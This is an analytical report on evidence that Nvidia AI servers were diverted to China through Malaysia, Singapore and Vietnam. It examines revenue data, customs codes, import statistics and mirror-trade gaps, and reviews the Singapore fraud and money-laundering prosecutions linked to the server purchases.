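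Nvidia no longer discloses how much it bills in Singapore, so the new table does not show whether business there has fallen. Taiwan accounts for 28 per cent of revenue in the table, probably because so many server assemblers have their headquarters there. Nvidia still warns that the end customer and the place of delivery may be elsewhere.

The change made it possible to test the old explanation, because Nvidia has published revenue for the quarter to July 2025 on both bases. By billing location, Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of $46.7 billion, or about $10 billion. By headquarters, all countries other than the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for only $959 million. Companies based in those three places must therefore have accounted for at least $9 billion of the revenue billed to Singapore, so nearly all of it came from foreign groups with offices in Singapore rather than from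 Singaporean companies. Kress's statement that the data-center customers were almost all American is consistent with this result, though it cannot be confirmed from the published totals.

In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's revenue from China was $17.1 billion by billing location and $25.0 billion by customer headquarters. Nvidia must therefore have billed at least $7.9 billion to addresses outside China for customers based in China or Hong Kong. It does not disclose how much of this it billed through Singapore, or for which products.

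Lawful sales could explain the $7.9 billion. Chinese companies could buy gaming cards and H20s without a US license for all of that year, and a Hong Kong card maker might well pay from an office abroad. Controlled chips would have needed a license under the headquarters test, wherever they went. Without a breakdown by product, an outsider cannot tell whether any of the revenue came from sales that needed a license.

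### Records that would settle it

Nvidia could answer part of the question by publishing a table of the billing address, delivery address and headquarters of each group of customers, for controlled chips only. But Nvidia knows most about the first stage of delivery. For later stages, server makers and resellers hold the useful records, which list the machines' serial numbers, delivery addresses and declared end users.

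Customs data can help show whether a shipment reached the declared country. They do not identify who uses the servers there, and they are unreliable if the goods were falsely described. To find diversion, officials would have to visit the declared data centers, check for the servers by serial number, and find out who controls the ones that are there.

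## The rise in server imports after 2023

Customs records are a better guide to where servers went than Nvidia's accounts, because they record shipments rather than invoices. Taiwan, home to most of the companies that assemble AI servers, exported $3.4 million worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2023 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. During those two years, Johor was filling new data centers and two large server makers began shipping from factories there, which could help explain an increase that many people took as a sign of smuggling. On a generous estimate, local data centers could have absorbed all of the hardware. The best public evidence of diversion involves about $3 billion over two years, a fraction of what Malaysia imported.

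### What the tariff codes mix together

Customs offices classify goods using Harmonized System codes, whose first six digits mean the same thing in nearly every country. The system has no code for AI servers. *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve, adds up trade under three codes and warns that the total includes ordinary products and misses some AI hardware.

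| Code | Official category | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units | AI servers and ordinary servers |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Add-on hardware that fits no other computer code |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | AI accelerators, graphics cards, motherboards, cases |

Nvidia puts complete servers under customs code 8471.50 and accelerators and graphics cards under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. An eight-chip AI server therefore has the same code as an office server costing a hundredth as much. Many published figures use only the four-digit heading 8471, which also covers laptops and disk drives.

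Two countries can also give the same shipment different customs codes. The Federal Reserve published monthly figures for Taiwan's exports to the United States as each side recorded them. The totals for 2024 are as follows.

| Code | Taiwan's recorded exports | US recorded imports |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | $15.9 billion | $15.9 billion |
| 8471.80 | $31.8 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 8473.30 | $6.8 billion | $25.0 billion |
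| Total | $54.5 billion | $47.6 billion |

Taiwanese and American trade figures for whole servers matched almost exactly. For much of the other trade, Taiwanese exporters apparently declared "units" and American importers declared "parts". Neither had an obvious reason to hide anything, so a large mismatch in 8471.80 or 8473.30 is weak evidence of smuggling. A mismatch in 8471.50 deserves more attention.

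### Malaysia's imports, and Thailand's

The public figures for Malaysia come from several series that count different sets of goods. "GPU" in the table stands for graphics processing unit, the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI.

| Period | Goods counted | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Computer systems from Taiwan | $3.4 million | Tom's Hardware |
| March 2024 | Computer systems from Taiwan | $402 million | Tom's Hardware |
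| March 2025 | Computer systems from Taiwan | $1.87 billion | Tom's Hardware |
| 2024 | GPUs from Taiwan | $4.88 billion | TrendForce |
| January to April 2025 | GPUs from Taiwan | $6.45 billion | TrendForce |
| 2025 | Everything under heading 8471, from all countries | $17.64 billion | TradeInt |

The GPU figures appeared in *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce. TrendForce took them from the news site TechNews, which got them from an X user who compiled Taiwanese government data. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* credits the same user, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other.

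Tom's Hardware reported that imports of computer systems rose 55,117 per cent between March 2023 and March 2025, and imports of GPUs about 3,400 per cent. The first figure is so high mainly because imports started at only $3.4 million, enough to buy about a dozen AI servers. The dollar amounts are also uncertain, as reported figures for March 2025 differ by up to 28 per cent. Tom's Hardware gave $1.87 billion in one article and $1.96 billion in another, while TrendForce, citing Taiwan's trade administration, gave $2.40 billion for computer systems.

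Much of the timing fits a worldwide pattern. World imports under the Federal Reserve's three codes stayed between $16 billion and $25 billion a month in 2022 and 2023, then climbed to $49.8 billion in July 2025. Computer imports rose generally because companies everywhere started buying AI hardware, and this happened around the same time as the sharp rise in Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia, which Tom's Hardware noted came right after the United States tightened its China rules. Malaysia still stands out, because world imports under the three codes grew only two and a half times between March 2023 and March 2025.

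The GPU series roughly tripled, from an average of less than $900 million a month in January and February 2025 to $2.74 billion in April. The diffusion rule, which was due to take effect on 15 May, may have caused the jump in March and April. A post quoted by Tom's Hardware suggested that buyers were rushing to beat the deadline, or that Malaysian companies were processing the goods before sending them elsewhere. Legitimate data center operators had as much reason as smugglers to buy before the rule took effect.

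The figure for 2025 comes from the trade-data vendor TradeInt and should be treated with some caution. TradeInt ranks ByteDance's local company second among Malaysian importers, with $5.09 billion, ahead of a refinery with $5.18 billion, so the list contains at least one error. If the ByteDance figure is roughly right and most of it was computer equipment, the company could account for more than a quarter of imports under the heading. Under the headquarters test, it could lawfully have bought only ordinary servers, storage and other hardware below the US thresholds without a license.

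Malaysia's official monthly releases are more recent but cover much broader categories of goods. In December 2025, imports of electrical and electronic products were RM8.9 billion higher than a year earlier (Department of Statistics Malaysia, 2026). Imports of all goods from China rose by RM7.9 billion and those from Taiwan by only RM1.1 billion. Taiwan's exports to all countries kept growing in 2026, by 44.2 per cent in the first eight months, according to Business Today's *Taiwan's Surging Exports Spillover To Malaysia's E&E Sector* (2026).

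There is much less evidence for Thailand. When Washington announced its new license rules in November 2026, Thai officials cited a "0.7% chip import share", according to a headline in The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). If that means the share of chips arriving from the United States, it excludes servers built in Taiwan, the relevant ones here. The figure doesn't show whether Thailand had a surge like Malaysia's.

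### How many servers the data centers could hold

If the servers stayed in Malaysia, somebody had to plug them in. The number of eight-chip servers that a group of data centers can run, and their cost, are roughly:

servers = running capacity × share used for AI servers ÷ power per server

value = servers × price per server

DC Byte's count of running capacity in Johor in mid-2025 was 487 MW. At 10 kilowatts per server, with half the capacity given to AI:

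servers = 487,000 kW × 0.5 ÷ 10 kW ≈ 24,000

The price can be estimated from a large importer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), by an AI research group, cites Bloomberg's finding that the Singapore company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs in hardware worth $4.6 billion. That is about $34,000 per GPU, or $270,000 for eight. So:

value = 24,350 × $270,000 ≈ $6.6 billion

Taiwan recorded $11.3 billion of GPU exports to Malaysia from January 2024 to April 2025. At about $270,000 and 10 kW per server, that would be 42,000 servers needing 420 MW, or 86 per cent of the data-centre capacity operating in Johor in mid-2025. That share seems high for a state whose first big data-centre tenants included companies storing data from video and shopping services, but the inputs to this estimate could be wrong by a wide margin.

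| Input | Value used | Plausible range | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running capacity | 487 MW | 400 to 600 MW | Survey firms differ by about a fifth, and the figure excludes the rest of Malaysia |
| Share used for AI | 50% | 25 to 90% | This is a guess, since operators seldom publish it |
| Power per server | 10 kW | 8 to 14 kW | Servers rarely run at their maximum, but Blackwell machines draw more than older ones |
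| Price per server | $270,000 | $180,000 to $407,000 | Prices vary with the chip model and date |

The price range comes from two seizures in Malaysia. Officials valued 30 servers at $12.2 million in October 2026, or $407,000 each, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports a seizure of 72 server units, which works out at about US$180,000 each (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Some of those units may have held fewer than eight chips. Chinese universities paid about $30,000 per restricted chip, or around $240,000 for eight, in contracts found by C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit networks.

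Johor's AI servers in mid-2025 would have been worth about $1.3 billion if all four inputs were at their lowest-value end, and about $27 billion if all were at their highest. The inputs are unlikely to all err in the same direction, but changing the share used for AI is enough to determine whether the estimate accounts for all the imports. A share of 50 per cent leaves $4.7 billion of them unexplained, while a share of 90 per cent leaves none. The import total is also uncertain, since it may include ordinary graphics hardware and the published figures for a single month differ by more than a quarter. The $4.7 billion is therefore not an estimate of smuggling.

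Some of the servers may have been waiting for power. Operators often take delivery before a building is ready, and in early 2025 they also had a reason to import before a US deadline. Johor gained about 710 MW of capacity between January 2025 and August 2026. If everything Malaysia imported under heading 8471 in 2025 had been AI servers, it would have needed about 650 MW, leaving little capacity for servers imported in 2026. But much of the heading is laptops and ordinary equipment, so the AI servers needed less than that.

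This calculation should exclude sites that are only planned. Joanna Gao (2026) reported in *Thailand pauses 49 data center projects* that Thailand had suspended construction on all 49 projects. In Malaysia, bankers said about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers had stalled, according to Shannon Teoh (2026) in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*.

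Knowing that a server is installed in Malaysia also does not establish who uses it. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the China-linked share of Southeast Asia's data center capacity at between 32 and 63 per cent. The wide range suggests that the share is hard to determine from outside. Renting a server in Johor to a Chinese company does not affect the import statistics, because the server remains in Malaysia.

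### Assembly and testing for onward sale

Some of the imported hardware went to factories. TrendForce (2025), citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, reported that the Taiwanese server builder Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023 and added a motherboard line in 2024. Super Micro began shipping from new production capacity in Johor at the end of 2024, with an output of up to 5,000 racks a month.

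If each eight-chip server holds $250,000 worth of Nvidia parts, a rack of four holds about $1 million worth. The $2.74 billion of GPUs that arrived in April 2025 would fill about 2,700 such racks, just over half of what Super Micro could build in a month. Its actual output may have been lower, and many racks hold ordinary servers or storage, so the calculation shows only that Johor had enough assembly capacity to use all the imported GPUs.

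Finished racks that leave Malaysia should appear in its export statistics. A server that a Johor factory builds from imported boards normally counts as a domestic export, while one that a company only tests and repacks counts as a re-export. In November 2025 re-exports of all goods rose 40.3 per cent from a year earlier to RM29.8 billion, while domestic exports rose 0.3 per cent to RM105.2 billion, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia (2025). Re-exports rose by about RM8.6 billion (US$2 billion), which was almost all of the growth in exports.

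This is weak evidence for testing and onward sale over assembly, because the totals cover all goods, from chips to fuel, and a fall in one domestic industry can hide a rise in another. Taiwan was one of the main destinations behind the increase in exports. Goods returning to Taiwan look more like trade within a shared electronics supply chain than smuggling to China.

China also exports computing hardware to Southeast Asia. The German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) lists Malaysia and Vietnam among the top destinations and says that Chinese manufacturers route exports through the region to other parts of the world. This may explain why so much of the rise in Malaysia's imports in December 2025 came from China. Equipment arriving from China is unlikely to be Nvidia servers bound for China.

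### Comparing Malaysian and Chinese records

The best statistical evidence for diversion comes from mirror data, meaning two countries' records of the same trade. Malaysia's recorded server exports to China should roughly match China's recorded server imports from Malaysia. An investigator compares the two totals for the same product codes and period, and looks for a gap that freight and goods still in transit don't explain.

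*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, which Isabel Juniewicz wrote for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' records of their server trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Freight and insurance usually add a few per cent to the importing country's figure, so they cannot explain a sixfold difference.

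Smuggling would produce this pattern if the sender misdeclared the servers and the recipient declared them correctly. The sender has a reason to misdeclare them, because Malaysia has required a permit for these exports since July 2025 and a false description also helps to avoid questions about US rules. The buyer in China has less reason, because selling the chips there is legal, as Epoch AI notes. The two Malaysian seizures are consistent with this explanation. The servers in the June 2026 case were declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times, and the shipment Fortune reported on was declared as electric components. Both shipments were bound for elsewhere in Asia.

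Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation, because China generally records imports by country of origin. If a Johor factory sells a server to a distributor in Singapore, which then sells it to China, Malaysia records an export to Singapore and China records an import from Malaysia. Neither record is false, and the server may be an ordinary one that needs no US license. This is a real possibility, since Wiwynn and Super Micro were both shipping from Johor for some or all of the period. Differences in the product codes the countries use could also contribute, though less if the gap is in 8471.50, where the American and Taiwanese records agreed closely. Diversion still seems the most likely explanation for a good part of the $3.2 billion, given what Malaysian officers have found in crates.

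At $270,000 per server, $3.2 billion would buy about 12,000 servers holding 95,000 chips. That sum is less than a fifth of the value of Malaysia's computer imports in 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate for chips smuggled to China by all routes in 2024 and 2025 is 466,000, with a 90 per cent range from 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million. Mirror data can miss much of this trade, because the comparison does not reveal goods that are misdeclared at both ends or that enter China through Hong Kong under another origin.

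Imports can be compared more directly with installed machines for one importer, Megaspeed. Epoch AI cites reporting that Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The uncataloged chips did not necessarily go to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of them did.

A few servers have been easier to trace. Vincent Liu, a spokesman for the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte, said on 30 November 2026 that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). This case shows that the route exists, but not how many servers have taken it.

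Analysts' conclusions tend to depend on which records they start with. TechNews and Tom's Hardware started with the import surge and raised the possibility of rerouting to China, while property researchers such as DC Byte, who count buildings and megawatts, describe a construction boom. Tom's Hardware also accepted that some of the machines were for local data centers, and TrendForce reported both Washington's suspicions and new Malaysian sites for Microsoft and Alibaba. Construction would explain the import surge as well as diversion would, so the surge alone is poor evidence of diversion. The gap between Malaysian and Chinese records is much better evidence because construction would not produce it.

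On 19 November 2026, a deputy minister told parliament that the Malaysian government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alyaa Alhadjri and Haspaizi Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

### Vietnam

Vietnam needs separate treatment because its factories import computer parts to make finished goods for export. A rise in its imports under 8473.30 could easily reflect more orders for a motherboard plant. In the Federal Reserve's figures, Vietnam's exports are therefore more informative than its imports. Its exports under the three codes fell by about 40 per cent between the first quarters of 2022 and 2023, then roughly quadrupled by the second quarter of 2025, while world imports under the same codes grew about 2.6 times. Nearly three quarters of Vietnam's exports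 in the latest quarter went to countries other than the United States.

This growth continued after the US began requiring licenses to export AI hardware to Vietnam in November 2023. Licensed AI hardware may have contributed, but ordinary servers and parts, which needed no such license, are the simpler explanation because Vietnam is a manufacturing country.

The evidence of diversion through Vietnam consists of small, specific shipments. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the open-source investigations group All Eyes on Wagner, used trade data to identify six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. In one case from 2024, the chips went from a Vietnamese company to a Chinese company with nearly the same name, which suggests a transfer within a corporate group more than a sale by a broker.

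C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, about the price of one eight-chip server. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records mentioned the chips, so its total would leave out any that smugglers declared as "computer components".

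Controlled servers have generally needed a US license to enter Vietnam, so American investigators can check their own government's files for the first shipment. If there is no license or valid exception, the seller may have broken US law before anyone sent the server on to China. Investigators lacked this advantage in Malaysia until November 2026.

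## The Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life prosecutions

Between February 2025 and November 2026, prosecutors in Singapore charged five people and six companies in connection with servers from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. They allege that several buyers lied to get the servers. No court has convicted any of the defendants.

The charges in what the Singapore press calls the "Nvidia chips case" describe two schemes. Three executives of a group of technology companies called Aperia allegedly told all three server makers that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would hold its servers and lease them to others. The police have not accused Li and the Aperia executives of taking part in each other's purchases.

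### The tip and the raids

The investigation began with an anonymous tip. K. Shanmugam, then minister for home affairs and for law, said the tip had not come from the United States or any other government, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). The Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025) reports that police and customs officers raided 22 locations on 26 February 2025, arrested nine people and seized documents and electronic records. The police were investigating 22 people and companies in all.

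The next day prosecutors charged Li and two men from Aperia, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, with one count of fraud each. Wei was Aperia's chief executive. The police describe Woon as its head of sales, while early press reports called him chief operating officer. The court papers did not name the supplier in Li's case and referred to the servers only as "the items", according to The Star's *Three men charged with fraud in Singapore case* (2025).

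More detail came out on 6 March. *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) reported that prosecutors named Dell as the supplier in the first charge against Wei and Woon and added a second charge involving Super Micro. The two men allegedly assured the suppliers that the servers would go only to the authorized end users. Prosecutors also named Super Micro as the supplier in Li's case and added a second charge against Li over access to a bank account.

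The prosecution asked to keep all three in custody for eight more days. Li's lawyer, Wendell Wong, objected that this was for the investigators' convenience. The prosecutor replied that Li might collude with others, and pointed to a close association between Li, Li's wife and a nominee shareholder (someone who holds shares on another's behalf) of a company in the case. The judge sided with the prosecution. A week later the court offered the men bail of S$1 million for Li, S$800,000 for Wei and S$600,000 for Woon.

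### The minister's account of the route

Shanmugam described the servers' route to reporters on 3 March 2025. He said Dell and Super Micro had supplied them, with the chips already inside, to companies based in Singapore, and the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He did not know whether they had stayed there. When a reporter asked whether any of the chips had reached China, and DeepSeek in particular, the minister said there was some basis for assuming the servers had gone on from Malaysia, but he did not want to speculate. He had asked the Malaysian and US governments for information and could not say how many servers were involved.

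The authorities had assessed that the servers "may contain" Nvidia chips and items subject to US export controls, but the minister, Shanmugam, said they did not know for certain. Chua's article, published in The Straits Times four days later, reported Shanmugam as saying that the servers likely contained controlled items, which is a stronger claim than the one in the transcript.

Shanmugam also spoke about declarations to Singapore's own agencies, in customs-related and other documents, about the servers' final destination. He said that if those declarations were false, the agencies had been defrauded. The fraud charges that the police have since described all concern statements to server makers instead. Singapore Customs opened an inquiry under two trade laws, but the police have listed no charges under either in their statements on the prosecutions.

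A lie about the end user is probably easier for prosecutors to prove than a lie about the final destination. They need to show only that the company named to the supplier was not going to be the end user, and much of the evidence for that should be in Singapore. For the final destination, they would need evidence of where the servers went after Malaysia, or where the buyers meant to send them. Prosecutors could not charge anyone with breaking the US chip rules, which Singapore does not enforce.

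### US$390 million of transactions

At the bail hearing on 13 March 2025, the prosecution gave the first indication of the case's scale, putting the sum involved at about US$250 million for Wei and Woon and US$140 million for Li (Devaraj, 2025, *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*). Some newspapers printed the total of US$390 million with a plain dollar sign, but *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (The Edge Malaysia, 2025) specifies US dollars.

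The US$390 million is the value of the transactions, not the defendants' profit or the suppliers' loss. In their statements, the police do not suggest that any supplier went unpaid. The sum would buy about 1,400 eight-chip AI servers at roughly US$270,000 each, but the police have not said which models the companies bought.

The prosecution also believed that Wei had received an eight-figure dividend, and Woon a seven-figure bonus, from a company involved in the case.

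The US$250 million figure dates from when Wei and Woon each faced two fraud charges, relating to two suppliers. They now face eight charges each, relating to three suppliers. The July 2026 police statement does not give a new total, which could well be higher.

### What Aperia allegedly told its suppliers

More than a year later, on 2 April 2026, prosecutors charged a fourth person, Aperia International's chief financial officer Jenny Lim, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to defraud Dell. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026), the three falsely told Dell's Singapore branch that Aperia International would be the end user of the servers. The Online Citizen's *Fourth individual charged in Singapore over fraud conspiracy linked to Nvidia chips* (2026) reported that the court set Lim's bail at S$350,000.

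The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes eight fraud charges against each of the three executives, covering purchases from Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. Each charge concerns a false statement that Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech or Aperia Cloud Services (II) would be the end user. Lim and Woon received their new charges on 1 July and Wei on 6 July.

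On 6 July prosecutors also charged the three companies, because the executives had allegedly made the statements as their key officers. Aperia International faces five counts, Aperia Cloud Services (II) two and A-Speed Infotech one, according to *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026).

These statements would be false if Aperia meant to hand the servers to someone else. Sending them to Malaysia would not alone make the statements false, because Aperia could have installed the machines in a rented hall in Johor, run them there and truthfully called itself the end user. An honest reseller would have had to name its customer, and from 17 November 2023 the supplier would also have had to consider who owned that customer under the headquarters test.

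### Li Ming and Luxuriate Your Life

Li's two fraud charges concern communications with Super Micro on two occasions in November 2023. Li allegedly claimed to be an employee of Luxuriate Your Life and said the company would keep the servers and rent them out. The police say Li controlled the company, which they have also charged with two counts of fraud.

Leasing out servers is lawful, so the alleged crime is falsely claiming that Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them out. In March 2025, newspapers summarized the accusation more simply as a false claim that the company would be the end user. The police have not said who received the servers.

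Li faces three other charges. One is fraudulent trading, or knowingly taking part in running Luxuriate Your Life's business for a fraudulent purpose. Another is abetting unauthorised access to a different company's bank account. Devaraj, describing the earlier version of this charge, dates the access to 19 June 2024 and says the account was at OCBC, a Singapore bank. Li allegedly used it to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life. The third is abetting a director of another company to neglect the duty of reasonable diligence. The police do not name the company in either of the last two charges or say whether it is the same one.

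Press reports about Li go further than the charges. Deccan Chronicle's *Chinese National Linked To Nvidia Chip Network* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report of November 2026 that Li helped build a network supplying computing capacity to Chinese customers. Even if true, this does not mean that any server entered China, because a company can supply computing capacity by renting out machines in Malaysia. US rules largely allowed such rentals at the time of the alleged fraud.

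### The money and the house

Prosecutors have charged the Aperia executives with acquiring or converting property that partly came from the alleged fraud. The charges fall under the Corruption, Drug Trafficking and Other Serious Crimes (Confiscation of Benefits) Act 1992, Singapore's main law against laundering the proceeds of crime. The police give the amounts in Singapore dollars.

| Defendant | Property | Approximate value | Part allegedly from crime |
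|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | House | S$55 million | S$38 million |
| Wei | Money in personal bank accounts | S$5.8 million | S$3.2 million |
| Lim | Money in personal bank accounts | S$1.2 million | S$1 million |
| Woon | Money in personal bank accounts | S$1.2 million | S$1 million |

The house, in Chee Hoon Avenue, is a "good class bungalow", Singapore's term for its most exclusive type of detached home. Wei allegedly put the S$38 million towards it between July and October 2024. The police issued an order forbidding its disposal and seized about S$1 million in bank accounts. Some reports, including Caproasia's *Singapore Police Charged 4 Individuals* (2026), which values the house at US$43 million, incorrectly describe it as seized.

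The alleged proceeds in the table total about S$43 million, or 13 per cent of the US$250 million (then S$334 million) in transactions that prosecutors attributed to Wei and Woon in March 2025. The percentage would be lower if the July charges cover more sales.

Li faces no money-laundering charge.

### The 917 servers

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged Superphi, NJ Global Financial and Shi Bingzhe, 34, who was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial when the companies bought servers from Aperia International. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that police allege the companies acquired 917 servers in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. NJ Global Financial faces 35 counts, Superphi six and Shi all 41.

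These are money-laundering charges in which the alleged proceeds are servers rather than money. If Aperia International got the servers by lying to its suppliers, the servers are benefits of a crime, and a company that buys them with reasonable grounds to believe this commits a separate offense. The prosecution accuses Shi of consenting to the purchases as a key officer. It does not have to show that Shi or the two companies said anything to Dell, Super Micro or Asus.

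The police described the new offenses as money laundering, and the charges are under the 1992 act, but press accounts confuse them with fraud. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026) refers to fraud in its headline and money laundering in its summary. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) says both that Shi consented to fraud and that Shi's charges are for laundering. The confusion may have started with the title of the police statement, the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026), which goes on to call it a case "involving fraud by false representation". *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) dates the charges to 12 November, a day earlier than the police do.

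The laundering charges depend heavily on the fraud charges. If a court found that Aperia International had told its suppliers the truth, the servers would probably not count as benefits of its fraud. If prosecutors can prove the alleged sales, they would also strengthen the fraud case, because a company that sells hundreds of servers to other firms is not their end user. Aperia could still argue that it meant to keep the servers when it ordered them, but 41 sales in ten months would make that hard to believe.

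In *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case*, an article on an identity-checking company's website, Boult (2026) puts the purchases at more than US$100 million and describes Shi as a Chinese national. Shi's nationality alone would not bring Superphi or NJ Global Financial under the headquarters test.

### Charges and maximum sentences

The table lists every charge the police had announced by 13 November 2026. The plea entries for Wei, Lim, Woon and Li are as of 1 July and come from ChinaTechNews' *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026).

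| Defendant | Charges | Dates of charges | Plea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering | 27 February and 6 March 2025, 6 July 2026 | None by 1 July; later said he would contest all charges |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | 27 February and 6 March 2025, 1 July 2026 | None by 1 July |
| Jenny Lim | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | 2 April and 1 July 2026 | None by 1 July |
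| Aperia International | 5 of fraud | 6 July 2026 | Said it would contest all charges |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | 2 of fraud | 6 July 2026 | Said it would contest all charges |
| A-Speed Infotech | 1 of fraud | 6 July 2026 | Said it would contest all charges |
| Li Ming | 2 of fraud, 1 each of fraudulent trading, computer misuse and abetting a director's neglect | 27 February and 6 March 2025, 1 July 2026 | None by 1 July |
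| Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud | July 2026 | None reported |
| Shi Bingzhe | 41 of money laundering | 13 November 2026 | None reported |
| Superphi | 6 of money laundering | 13 November 2026 | None reported |
| NJ Global Financial | 35 of money laundering | 13 November 2026 | None reported |

The maximum sentences apply to each charge separately.

| Offense | Maximum for a person | Maximum for a company |
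|---|---|---|
| Fraud by false representation | 20 years in prison, a fine, or both | A fine |
| Money laundering | 10 years, a fine of S$500,000, or both | A fine of S$1 million or twice the alleged benefits, whichever is greater |
| Fraudulent trading | 7 years, a fine of S$15,000, or both | No company charged |
| Computer misuse | 2 years, a fine of S$5,000, or both | No company charged |
| Abetting a director's neglect | 12 months or a fine of S$5,000 | No company charged |

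For the two companies that bought from Aperia, the alternative fine of twice the value of the alleged benefits on each count could be far larger than S$1 million. If Boult's figure is right, the average purchase was worth at least US$2.4 million.

### What the charges leave out

The police do not identify the server models or the chips inside them in their statements, and prosecutors do not need to identify either to prove fraud. A false end-user statement about an ordinary office server could support the same charge.

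Prices are only weak evidence of which chips the servers contained. If the 917 servers cost just over US$100 million, they averaged about US$109,000 each, well below the roughly US$270,000 price of an eight-chip machine. In that case, many may have had fewer or older chips, or none controlled by US rules. But "more than US$100 million" could also mean much more, and 917 servers at US$270,000 each would cost about US$248 million.

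The charges do not trace the servers beyond Malaysia either. The November charges identify Aperia International's customers for 917 of them, but not where the customers put them. At 10 kilowatts each, those 917 servers would draw about 9 megawatts, less than 2 per cent of the data center capacity running in Johor in mid-2025. Malaysia therefore had room for all of them, but they could just as easily have been shipped out of the country.

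The Singapore government had still not named the servers' final destination in November 2026. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), which is mainly about another company in the wider investigation, confirmed that companies under investigation had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia. The police were investigating whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. They had sought information about Super Micro, and complained to US officials in July 2025 that the company was giving limited cooperation. They repeated the request for help several times from September, but had received little by 12 November 2026.

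Prosecutors could therefore win every fraud charge without proving that any chips reached China, and an acquittal would not prove that the servers stayed in Malaysia.

### The defense and the next hearings

Wei and the three Aperia companies will contest all the charges, their lawyers at WongPartnership said on 6 July 2026. The lawyers said their clients were cooperating with the authorities so that the review of the alleged offenses would take account of "regulatory flux". They described the purchases as commercial transactions, subject to the rules of several jurisdictions, with suppliers and customers in the United States and elsewhere.

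The fraud charges are about what Aperia told its suppliers, so changes in US licensing rules during the period covered by the charges would not affect whether its statements about the end user were true. The headquarters test took effect in November 2023, and the US government published the diffusion rule in January 2025. Confusion over the rules might still help the defendants argue that they were not dishonest, for example if they had misunderstood what a supplier meant by "end user".

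Li's lawyer contested the detention in March 2025 but did not dispute the S$1 million bail a week later. Neither position concerned whether the statements to Super Micro were true.

The first four defendants were due at a pre-trial conference on 3 July 2026, and Wei and the Aperia companies at another on 14 August. Boult described the cases against the first four defendants as still pending on 13 November. Shi, Superphi and NJ Global Financial are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

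## What Singapore law can punish

In the Aperia and Luxuriate Your Life cases, prosecutors have charged people with lying to server makers and laundering the proceeds, but not with export offenses. The US chip rules are not part of Singapore law, so breaching them by sending a server to China is not in itself a crime in Singapore. Singapore's own export control law is aimed at weapons and has no entry for AI chips. But lying to obtain a server can be a crime in Singapore wherever the server ends up.

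### The Strategic Goods (Control) Act

Singapore's export control law is the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, in force since 1 January 2003. The *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002) allows the minister to add any military or dual-use goods to the control list by order, without going back to parliament. Dual-use goods have both a civilian use and a military or weapons-related one.

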